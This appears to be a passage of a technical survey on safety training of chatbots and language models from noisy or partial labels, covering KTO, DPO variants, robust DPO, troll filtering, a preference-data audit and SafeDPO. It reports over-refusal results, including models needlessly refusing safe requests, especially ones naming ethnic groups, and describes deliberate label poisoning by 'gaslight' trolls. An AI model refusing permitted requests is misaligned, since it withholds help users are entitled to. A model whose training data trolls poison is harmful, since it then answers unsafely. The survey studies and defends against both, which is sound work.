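| Fine-tuning on all the dialogue | 2.825 | 15.7 |
| Fine-tuning on safe messages only | 1.163 | 8.0 |
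| LOT, only the push away from toxic | 1.270 | 7.7 |
| LOT, only the pull toward safe | 1.229 | 7.0 |
| LOT, both | 0.610 | 7.3 |

Either term alone did no better than leaving the unsafe messages out of the training data. Using both cut toxicity by about another half. One likely reason the single terms did no better is that the team trained LOT on the whole dataset, including the unsafe messages, so the cross-entropy term reinforced some of the behavior that the JS terms had to undo. The team did not try training on only the safe messages while adding the push away from toxic text.

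The difference comes from a small number of replies. The toxicity scores have no stated unit, but if they are percentages of replies to the 2,598 test messages, the model trained with LOT gave about 16 toxic replies and the model trained on safe messages gave about 30. A single classifier produced the scores, and the models saw only one message at a time, although people often need several turns to provoke a chatbot.

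Human judges found LOT more than three times as safe as the model fine-tuned on all the dialogue, and nearly twice as safe as Defender, which masks words likely to have caused a toxic reply and generates the reply again. Khalatbari and colleagues call these two the best-performing alternatives. But the model trained only on safe messages had a much lower toxicity score than either, and the judges did not compare LOT with it.

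Like the original Cringe loss, LOT works without matched pairs, but its alternatives come from helper models trained for the purpose instead of from the model in training. LOT doesn't save any labeling, since the helper models needed the same labels as data cleaning, which Khalatbari and colleagues object to because it takes human work. The labels covered 42,049 safe and 27,225 offensive messages.

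### Learning from bad responses alone

A developer with only bad responses can train a model to make them less likely, but the loss then doesn't favor sensible replies over other alternatives. A model could minimize it by answering every provocation with random characters. A similar problem appeared in the BlenderBot 3x experiments, where training that only penalized unsafe replies made the model incoherent.

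In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) propose Distributional Dispreference Optimization, which needs people to label only the bad responses and has the model generate the responses to compare them with. They argue that people recognize bad responses more reliably than good ones, and that many responses labeled as preferred in public datasets are harmful.

For each context x with a bad response y⁻, the model writes K responses of its own, y₁ … y_K. With the settings used in the experiments, the loss is

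L = −log σ( (β/K) · Σᵢ log(p(yᵢ | x) / p_ref(yᵢ | x)) − β · log(p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)) )

This is the DPO loss with an average over K responses in place of the single better response. The team used K = 11 and β = 0.1. If ten of the eleven responses to the driving-test message are kind and one is a mild insult, the insult gets only one-eleventh of the training signal that makes responses more likely. In ordinary DPO, an insult wrongly marked as the better response would get all of it.

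The team trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 contexts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared the responses with those of the original Alpaca:

| Training | Source of good responses | Harmfulness (lower is safer) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
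| Gradient ascent on bad responses | None | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO loss without its good half | None | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | People's preferences | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% |
| DPO | People's preferences | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO | The model | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| New method | The model | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| New method, no special instructions | The model | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

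Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of the bad responses, much as He and Glass's training did. Duan and colleagues say that it caused "catastrophic unlearning", a loss of general abilities, but their figures suggest that it hardly changed the model. The trained model scored 38.63 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 38.61 for the original, and its other scores also stayed close. It won only about 20% of comparisons, but it didn't necessarily lose the rest, because GPT-4 could also call a tie.

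Removing the good half from DPO leaves the loss log(1 + (p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x))^β), which can fall only if the bad response becomes less likely. This version did almost as well as DPO with both halves. In this dataset, the responses that people preferred added very little to safety, probably because many of them were not safe. The result is weaker evidence of what a carefully checked good response would add.

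Self-generated responses helped much more, but only because the model wrote them under instructions that included moral ones. Without those instructions, the harmfulness score rose from −4.27 to 1.09, close to the original model's score. The method therefore replaces human-labeled good responses with written guidance, much as contrastive prompting does. Without guidance, an unsafe model writes unsafe alternatives, which leaves little contrast to train on.

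The new method was safer than DPO on the same self-generated responses, but less helpful. It was also safer than DPO trained on the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which used about 23 times as many human labels and scored −3.16 for harmfulness. The harmfulness score came from a reward model trained on closely related data, but two human judges who rated responses to 200 requests also found the new method's responses the least harmful.

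Another test added good responses that GPT-4o had checked. With Phi-3-mini, a newer model, harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. In the repetition experiment with Pairwise Cringe, the good half also improved the quality of the text more than it reduced repetition.

Producing the data mainly requires computing power. Duan and colleagues generated most of the responses before training, because generating them during training was slow and hardly improved the results.

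### Labels without pairs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for data in which each response has a binary label and no partner. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO judges each response in a similar way. It measures how much likelier the response has become since training began:

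r = log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x))

It then compares r with a reference point z₀, which estimates how far the model has moved in general. As *SLIME* (2026) sets it out, the loss has two cases:

- for a good response, λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))
- for a bad response, λ_U · σ(β(r − z₀))

The first falls as a good response becomes more likely relative to z₀, and the second falls as a bad response becomes less likely. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of response counts.

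Ideally, z₀ would be the average of r over everything the model might say, but sampling that many responses would be slow. KTO instead pairs messages in each small batch with replies to other messages, such as a message about a new puppy with the sympathetic reply about the driving test. It averages r over these mismatched pairs and uses zero if the average is negative. If training makes a good response more likely only by making similar text more likely after any message, z₀ rises too and the model gains little.

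KTO can use an insult or a kind reply without its counterpart. But the unknown quantity Z(x) does not cancel as it does in DPO, so a response's score depends partly on its context.

The two losses also differ on difficult examples. KTO's pressure is strongest when r equals z₀ and fades in both directions. With β = 0.1 and both weights set to 1, the pressure peaks at 0.025 but is only 0.0018 for an insult that has become more likely, with r 40 units of log-probability above z₀. DPO would apply 0.098, near its maximum, to a pair whose gap had moved 40 units the wrong way. Fading can protect the model from a wrong label, but it can also prevent the model from learning a correct label that is hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and expect DPO to work better when preference data is clean and consistent.

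"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" mainly tested KTO on preference pairs split into separate good and bad responses. To see whether KTO still benefited from the pairing, the paper discarded 90% of the good responses before training Llama-7B, so most bad responses no longer had a partner. It raised λ_D, the weight on good responses, to 13.33 to compensate. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs, according to GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together.

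Another test used only one response per context, which removed 72% of the data. After KTO on the remaining data, Mistral-7B beat the dataset's own answers in 63.1% of comparisons, versus 60.0% after DPO on the pairs and 65.2% after KTO on all the responses. The margins of error were about 3.6 points, so the lead over DPO could be chance.

Both tests were easier for unpaired training than a real safety dataset might be. The team removed responses at random, so good and bad responses still came from the same kinds of context. If a developer collects bad responses from hostile conversations and good ones from friendly chat, the model may learn to associate the labels with the kind of conversation instead of the behavior.

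Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting responses so that the good ones together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones together. They suggest that preventing toxicity may require more weight on the bad responses, but they do not test this.

KTO can also be adapted for bad responses alone. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), a paper on making models forget particular information, uses such a version as a baseline. The baseline's reference point is how far the model's predictions for a fixed reply, "I don't know", have shifted. That reply suits a question the model shouldn't answer, but it would be a strange response to someone upset about a brother's driving test.

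### What ignoring the pairs costs

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared KTO and DPO on safety data. They trained LLaMA-7B on general instructions and 10,796 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response to the same request. DPO used these as matched pairs, whereas KTO treated the responses separately. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model wrongly answered. Of the three tests, only the first came from the same dataset as the training data.

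| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

On familiar requests, KTO did nearly as well as DPO, but on DataAdvisor it failed to refuse about 14 times as many harmful requests. Both models wrongly refused at most about 2% of harmless requests, so DPO's advantage did not come from refusing everything. A language model judged the answers, and its safety judgments matched those of human judges 98.4% of the time.

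This comes closer to measuring what pairing adds to safety than the AlpacaFarm comparison of the two Cringe losses, which measured general helpfulness. But pairing may not explain the whole gap. Janiak and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for both methods, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's. Janiak and colleagues also set β to 0.5 for KTO and 0.1 for DPO, so KTO's pressure faded sooner. Better settings might have made the KTO-trained model safer, but the comparison can't show by how much.

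Other results show a smaller gap. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), average scores for KTO and DPO differed by about 1.5 points on one safety test and 3.5 on another.

### Good examples in the prompt

Developers who have only good responses can fine-tune a model on them. In Duan and colleagues' test, this reduced harmfulness but lowered the model's MMLU score from 38.61 to 33.20. Adding bad examples can help a great deal, as generated bad replies did in Das and Srihari's experiment.

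The other option is to put the good responses in the prompt, as Meade and colleagues did with conversations from ProsocialDialog. They compared this with several other methods on DiaSafety, using OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Method | Safety data used | Replies classified as safe | Replies judged to fit the context | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | None | 57.8% | 88.0% | 42.9% |
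| Self-Debias | None | 67.2% | 85.4% | 51.8% |
| Fine-tuning | Good replies | 74.2% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | Good replies | 77.6% | 87.0% | 69.1% |
| Director | Good and bad labels | 79.8% | 72.0% | 43.0% |

The win rates are based on GPT-3.5's comparisons of the methods' replies for helpfulness, relevance, detail and respect. Self-Debias uses a prompt to draw on the model's existing knowledge of toxic text, then steers the reply away from such text.

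The examples in the prompt worked at least as well as fine-tuning on similar data, and they kept the replies more relevant. Director, which was trained on both kinds of label, was only 2.2 points safer by this classifier. Its lead was larger on the Perspective API, at 97.5% to 89.3%. Meade and colleagues suspect that Perspective wrongly flagged some good replies because it scores them without their context. A reply that repeats an insult to object to it can look toxic on its own.

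The examples did not make replies to harmless messages worse. On a set of everyday conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 83.2% to 89.9%, and a larger model's word overlap with human replies rose slightly. But replies became more alike, and human judges sometimes found them less interesting. On ProsocialDialog, judges found OPT-30B more engaging without the examples in 45.8% of comparisons and more engaging with them in 35.3%. On DiaSafety, they preferred the version with examples in 54.2% of comparisons and the version without them in 26.7%.

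With this approach, a developer can easily fix a newly discovered weakness by adding a suitable example, without retraining the model. However, somebody still has to write the good replies. Meade and colleagues had 42,000 existing conversations to choose from. The model also has to process the examples for every reply, which makes it more expensive to run. The experiments used at most two turns of conversation, so they don't show whether the examples still help after a long series of provocations.

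### No labels at all

Without labels, a developer has to find some other sign that a response is safe. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals*, use popularity. Their method, TEMP, assumes that most replies to similar messages are safe and that unsafe ones are rare and unlike one another. It works in four steps:

1. Group the training examples by the subject of the context.
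2. Within each subject, group replies with similar meanings.
3. For each original reply, draw a replacement, strongly favoring the largest groups.
4. Train a small model, T5-small, to rewrite each original reply as its replacement.

The third step depends on exaggerating the differences in group size. If the replies to a subject fall into groups of six, three and one, drawing a reply at random would pick the smallest group 10% of the time. TEMP can instead weight each group by exp(N/τ), where N is its size and τ is a setting. With τ = 1, it would pick the smallest group only 0.6% of the time.

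Liang and colleagues tested the rewriting model on unsafe replies from DiaSafety, after training it on data with different shares of unsafe replies:

| Unsafe replies in the training data | Rewritten replies that were safe |
|---|---|
| 4% | 78.2% |
| 10% | 61.9% |
| 30% | 43.7% |

The method therefore gets worse as unsafe replies become more common. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a marker word into replies from a booking assistant to stand for unsafe content. When the marker was common, one version of TEMP raised the share of affected conversations from 13.5% to 26.8%. A version that always chose the largest group cut the share to 2.5%.

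The assumption that most replies are safe may often be wrong in open conversation. Baheti and colleagues found that people on Reddit often agree with offensive comments. If the agreeing replies resembled one another more than the objections did, TEMP could select agreement as the safe answer.

TEMP can also use binary labels to remove known unsafe replies before choosing replacements. This raised DialoGPT's share of safe replies from 73.5% to 76.0%, compared with 73.7% when the developer replaced flagged replies with a canned response. BlenderBot improved less with TEMP (from 54.8% to 59.9%) than with canned responses (to 63.7%).

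Liang and colleagues also report that TEMP's replies were much more engaging than canned ones, scoring 45.8 against 24.5 for DialoGPT. But they used a model trained to recognize positive sentiment to measure engagement. A cheerful reply can score well without being interesting, and a canned message about a sensitive subject is likely to score badly.

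## What happens when the labels are wrong?

Random labeling mistakes weaken training but rarely reverse it. In experiments that measured general quality, models got only a little worse until about 30% of the labels were wrong. Mistakes that cluster around one subject or one group of users can be more dangerous, because correct labels elsewhere don't cancel them out.

Safety data also contains pairs in which even the better response is harmful, and more careful labeling can't fix them. In an audit of Anthropic's public preference data, about 44% of the responses that workers had chosen as less harmful were still harmful. Such a pair can teach a model to give a harmful response even though the ranking is correct.

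### Kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | Where the errors fall |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | A worker clicks the wrong button | Anywhere, with equal chance |
| Honest disagreement | Two people differ over whether "He's probably just a bit slow" is offensive | Mostly on close cases |
| Bad faith | A user gives every insult a thumbs up | On labels from certain users |
| Classifier mistake | A safety classifier misses insults that contain no swear words | On every response of that type |
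| Unsafe preferred response | A worker correctly ranks a mild insult above a cruel one | On pairs with no safe response |

Published error rates often mix several of these. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the usual rate at 20% to 40% of preference pairs. They count a preference as wrong if it conflicts with a trusted source, such as an expert, so the figure includes some honest disagreement. It is also unclear how much of the disagreement over BlenderBot 3's messages is error. Crowdworkers approved of 45.8% of the messages that users had marked inappropriate.

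Having more people label each response helps with random mistakes, since a majority will usually outvote them. It doesn't settle a real disagreement between labelers, and running the same classifier again repeats its mistake.

### What one wrong label does

Under a binary loss, each response has its own label, so a wrong label affects one response. If somebody marks the insult in the driving-test example as good, the cross-entropy loss raises the probability of each of its words. The strength of this push is one minus the word's probability, so if the model has learned to give "idiot" a probability of only 2%, the wrong label pushes it back up with a strength of 0.98. If somebody marks the sympathetic reply as bad, the Cringe loss pushes the probabilities of its words down instead.

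With DPO, one swapped pair makes the insult more likely and the sympathetic reply less likely. The swapped pair's weight also grows as the model improves, because DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels conflict with what the model has learned, even when the label is wrong. Suppose that β is 0.1 and training has already widened the gap between the two replies by 40 units of log-probability in favor of the sympathetic one. A correct pair now has a weight of 0.0018, while a swapped pair has a weight of 0.098, about 55 times as much.

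### The mathematics of random swaps

Suppose people always prefer one response to another, but a share e of the labels have the two the wrong way round. Let m be the reward gap, which in DPO is β times the growth in the log-probability gap since training began. The average loss is

−(1 − e) · log σ(m) − e · log σ(−m)

Its slope is σ(m) − (1 − e), so the loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − e. Solving for m gives

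m = log((1 − e) / e)

When no labels are swapped, a wider gap always lowers the loss. With 20% of the labels swapped, the best-fitting gap is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The last column of the table shows how much the best fit raises the odds of the good response over the bad one, compared with the reference model.

| Labels swapped | Best-fitting reward gap | Rise in the odds with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
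| 0% | No limit | No limit |
| 10% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion times |
| 20% | 1.39 | 1 million times |
| 30% | 0.85 | 4,800 times |
| 40% | 0.41 | 58 times |
| 50% | 0 | None |

Random swaps therefore limit the gap but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are wrong. If the 20% reflects honest disagreement, a gap of 1.39 correctly matches people's preferences.

This result depends on averaging. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so correct labels can outweigh a swapped one only if the model generalizes across similar pairs. A large model trained for long enough may instead memorize the swapped pair.

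Averaging also fails when errors cluster. If 1% of the pairs concern one subject and 60% of their labels are wrong, those errors affect only 0.6% of all pairs. But the best-fitting gap for that subject is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so the model learns to prefer the wrong response on it. This happened to the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on user reactions. Wrong labels on about 0.3% of the data made it usually reject proper refusals.

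### Losses that allow for swaps

Conservative DPO limits how sure the model can become about any pair by mixing in the loss for the opposite ranking:

(1 − e) · L(as labeled) + e · L(swapped)

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes a cautious loss that aims for a preference probability of 1 − e instead of 1, where e is the assumed share of swapped labels. With e = 0.2, the target gap for each pair is 1.39, which limits the damage from memorizing a swapped pair but doesn't correct the swap. If 20% of the labels are in fact wrong, the errors and the cautious loss both shrink the gap, and the best-fitting gap falls to log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75.

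Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead of adding it:

[(1 − e) · L(as labeled) − e · L(swapped)] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. Since 80% of the labels are correct, the loss for the true ranking has an average weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The loss for the false ranking has an average weight of 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The average loss therefore equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels, and the limit of 1.39 disappears.

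Robust DPO adds 0.33 to the sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient for every pair, without identifying which labels are wrong. A swapped pair therefore pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than it would under DPO, so the method relies on correct pairs outnumbering swapped ones. The loss on a single pair also has no lower limit, so training can keep widening the gap between the two responses in a swapped pair that the model has memorized.

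The proof assumes that the developer knows e and that every pair has the same chance of a swap. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning e by cross-validation, which means trying several values and comparing the results on held-out data. If the true swap rate is 20% and the developer guesses 10%, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.1), or 1.95. If the developer guesses 30%, widening the gap lowers the loss more than it would with clean data. No single value is right if labels on one subject are much less reliable than labels on another.

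Label noise also increases the amount of data needed. In theory, if a fraction e of the labels are flipped, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

To test the method, the team trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used 10,000 preference pairs and swapped labels with a probability of 40%. A sentiment model scored the finished reviews:

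| Training | Average score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

SLiC is another preference-pair method. The test conditions were close to ideal for robust DPO, because the swaps were random and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. The test also measured how positive the reviews were, which has little to do with safety.

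### How much noise can preference training tolerate?

Gao and colleagues tested a wider range of error rates on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in conversation. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, added errors to 5% to 50% of them, and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on the result. The errors came from swapping labels at random, swapping them mostly in pairs with similar scores, or adding random amounts to the scores. The team then used the reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of the same model before DPO.

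When fewer than 30% of the preferences were wrong, 10 more percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the preferences were wrong and did harm only when they were completely random. At a given error rate, the three kinds of error did about equal damage, but none of them was concentrated on a particular subject.

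Keeping the model closer to its reference version did not generally help, but removing doubtful pairs sometimes did. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs where the reward model's confidence in which response was better met a threshold, such as 80%. This threshold removed more than half the data but still improved results for two of the three kinds of error. It did not help with randomly swapped labels, which are just as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because the filter used the same reward model that defined the correct answers.

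*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) explains why some datasets tolerate more errors than others. Its theory treats the model's internal states for two kinds of example as two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, and there are enough examples, the model's error on new examples stays near zero until the swap rate e approaches 50%. If the clusters overlap, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as in the theory of robust DPO.

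Im and Li tested this on statements that Anthropic had collected about an AI's attitudes. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that can't communicate. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with up to half the labels swapped, then measured how often it ranked the answers to new statements correctly.

Accuracy fell with fewer wrong labels on the safety-precautions set, where the average internal states of the two groups were only 5.1 units apart, than on the acausal-trades set, where they were 18.3 apart. An instruction-trained version of the model separated the groups more clearly and stayed accurate with more wrong labels, while a smaller model did worse on both. Although the safety-precautions set is related to safety, the test measured only ranking, and a model that ranks two answers correctly may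 still give an unsafe reply in conversation.

A newer method also reports good results with noisy labels. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, add a penalty for certain tokens in the worse response, namely those whose probability has risen unusually far above the reference model's. They randomly swapped 20% of the training pairs and measured the drop in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general quality:

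| Method | Drop in win rate with 20% of pairs swapped |
|---|---|
| DPO | 8.7% |
| TIS-DPO | 5.4% |
| T-REG | 4.1% |
| TLRS-DPO | 2.9% |

TIS-DPO and T-REG also treat some tokens differently from others. Ji and Wan attribute their method's advantage to its focus on a few risky tokens. But in a swapped pair, the response marked as worse is the better one, so the penalty falls on the wrong text. Their explanation therefore needs more support.

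The TLRS-DPO study tested safety only with the original labels. TLRS-DPO's replies were safe 86.8% of the time, compared with 76.2% for DPO. Neither this study nor the one by Gao and colleagues added errors to the labels and then measured how safely a model replied.

### Telling helpful users from trolls

A user who gives false labels on purpose often does so repeatedly, which offers a way to find them. Ju, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to test this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a safety classifier on 200 messages, about ten from each simulated user. In most tests, half the data came from helpers who labeled everything correctly and half came from one type of troll.

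The filters divide the training data into parts. For each part, they train a classifier on the rest of the data and compare its predictions for that part with the users' labels. One filter removes every label that differs from the prediction, another removes all the data from users whose labels differ too often, and a third does both. The table shows the classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labeled messages after each kind of filtering. The last column shows the error rate after removing exactly the bad data.

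| Who supplied the other half of the data | No filter | Remove labels | Remove users | Remove both | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Trolls who reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with harder messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Trolls who call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Trolls who call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
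| Lazy users who often label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| "Gaslight" trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Removing both doubtful labels and suspicious users worked best against most trolls, but it also discarded good data. When trolls reversed 80% of labels, this method removed 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad.

Gaslight trolls send only subtly unsafe messages and mark them all safe. Against these trolls, all three filters made the classifier worse. The training data contained no correctly labeled messages of this kind, so the classifier had little basis for recognizing them as unsafe. Ju and colleagues consider this behavior realistic and leave the problem unsolved.

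They also tried a softer filter, which averages each label's trust score with the scores of the same user's other labels. If a label scores 0.6 but the user's other labels average 0.2, weighting the two equally gives 0.4. On 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, a version of this filter found poor messages more accurately than a filter that judged each message alone.

SafetyMix measures a classifier's accuracy, not the safety of a chatbot's replies. The benefit may also be smaller with public feedback, because each simulated user supplied about ten labels, while BlenderBot 3's users rated few of its messages. Filtering out unreliable users only slightly improved the BlenderBot 3x team's reward model.

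### An audit of Anthropic's preference data

None of these filters would find a harmful response that somebody correctly preferred to a worse one. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that such responses are common in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. The workers who provoked Anthropic's models for the "harmless" part of the dataset had no definition of harm.

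The auditors read about 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred replies in this part and judged each one on its own:

| Type of preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, such as a refusal or an explanation of the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful, such as nonsense or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful | 43.7% |

Only one auditor checked each reply, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a developer who assumes that "preferred" means "good" will clearly train on many bad replies. Standard DPO makes this worse, because it usually starts with fine-tuning on the preferred replies.

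The contexts also varied in seriousness. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record this difference, so training gives every request equal weight.

To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had not had extensive safety training. They used fine-tuning followed by DPO, then tested the models on XSTest. The first figure in each table cell is the share of safe requests the model refused, and the second is the share of unsafe requests it refused.

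| Model | Helpful data only | Full dataset | Full dataset without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

The harmlessness data made all three models refuse more unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. The test counted any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so some of these "refusals" were expressions of confusion. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large used the word "sorry" in 20% of its responses, sometimes to say that it didn't understand the question. One would expect this from data in which almost half of the preferred replies were failures.

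Needless refusals also varied with the social group mentioned in the request. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 20% of those with the word "older" and 30% of those with "young". The words "young" and "old" were more common in the helpful part of the dataset, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part. A model can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of danger if that name appears mostly in hostile requests during training.

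To test this explanation, the auditors removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. Needless refusals fell for almost all the groups, but all three models also refused fewer unsafe requests, so deleting the examples is a poor remedy. A developer could instead add harmless conversations that mention the same groups, though the audit did not test this.

Chehbouni and colleagues argue, with support from their experiment, that poor data causes some of the needless refusals that developers often describe as a tradeoff for safety.

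### Using safety labels to correct the pairs

SafeDPO is designed for datasets in which people rank responses by helpfulness and also mark each response safe or unsafe. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use the safety marks to change the pairs before training:

| Preferred response | Other response | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Stays as it is |
| Unsafe | Safe | The two responses swap places |
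| Unsafe | Unsafe | The program discards it |

These rules treat every unsafe response as having a reward of minus infinity. Any safe response then ranks above any unsafe one, and the ideal model never gives an unsafe response. The method needs no reward model and otherwise works like DPO.

Kim and colleagues also add a margin Δ for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response:

L = −log σ(m − Δ)

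With Δ = 2, the sigmoid factor in the gradient starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5 and falls to 0.5 only when the reward gap reaches 2. *BSO* (2026), a paper on a related method, calls this margin a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the original objective. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the ideal solution unchanged, and found that SafeDPO was already quite safe with Δ = 0. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

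They trained a version of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge:

| Training | Unsafe requests that got a harmless reply | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ranked by helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, without pairs whose preferred response was unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, ranked by harmlessness | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
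| SACPO | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SACPO trains first for helpfulness and then for safety. The second row shows why dropping bad pairs is not enough. In some of the dropped pairs, the unsafe response was more helpful than the safe one, and a model has to learn to put safety first in these cases. SafeDPO keeps these pairs but reverses their order, so that the safe response is preferred.

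The swap can't be the only reason for SafeDPO's result, because ranking by harmlessness also tends to put safe responses above unsafe ones. SafeDPO also discards pairs of two unsafe responses and uses the margin. The model with the perfect score needlessly refused 31 of 250 safe requests, about three times as many as the model trained with harmlessness ranking.

Five human annotators rated responses to 100 questions and confirmed that SafeDPO improved safety, but they also found its responses less helpful. Average safety rose from 0.43 before preference training to 0.943 with SafeDPO, while average helpfulness fell from 0.868 to 0.499. Safe RLHF scored about the same as SafeDPO on both measures. GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the most helpful method, perhaps because GPT-4 tends to count safety as part of helpfulness.

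SafeDPO moves the problem of wrong labels from the rankings to the safety marks. Suppose that 5% of the safety marks are wrong and that the errors are independent. Applying the rules to each kind of pair shows how often an unsafe response would end up as the preferred one:

| True safety of the preferred and other response | Correct action | Pairs that end up favoring an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
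| Safe, safe | Keep | 0% |
| Safe, unsafe | Keep | 0.25% |
| Unsafe, safe | Swap | 5% |
| Unsafe, unsafe | Discard | 9.75% |

Pairs of two unsafe responses are the most vulnerable to labeling errors, because marking either response safe brings the pair back into training. A second check on responses marked safe would catch many of these errors. If a classifier labels the responses, its errors won't be independent, and it may wrongly mark both safe for the same reason.

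### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling by people | More human judgments | Mistakes that most people share |
| Dropping doubtful pairs | Lost data, and a model to find the pairs | Random slips on clear pairs |
| Filtering users | Correct labels from the users removed | Gaslight trolls, and users with few labels |
| Robust DPO | More training pairs, and an estimate of e | Clustered errors and unsafe preferred responses |
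| SafeDPO | A safety mark for every response, and more needless refusals | Wrong safety marks |

When labeling errors are random, the choice between relabeling and a robust loss depends on how much a pair of responses costs to produce compared with labeling it. If each person errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three errs 10.4% of the time. Under the theory of Chowdhury and colleagues, matching 10,000 clean pairs would take about 27,800 pairs with one label each, or 15,900 pairs with three labels each. Using three labels per pair requires about 47,800 labels instead of 27,800, so it is cheaper if producing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labeling it once. When a model writes the responses, collecting more pairs will often be the better choice.

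Automatic relabeling is cheaper than asking people, but it can introduce new errors. When Ju and colleagues reversed suspicious labels, the error rate with ordinary trolls was 23%, compared with 19% when they removed those labels. Peng and colleagues had far more success by correcting one known problem, users' complaints about proper refusals, but their model became somewhat less helpful. A developer who corrects labels for safety should therefore test for needless refusals afterward.
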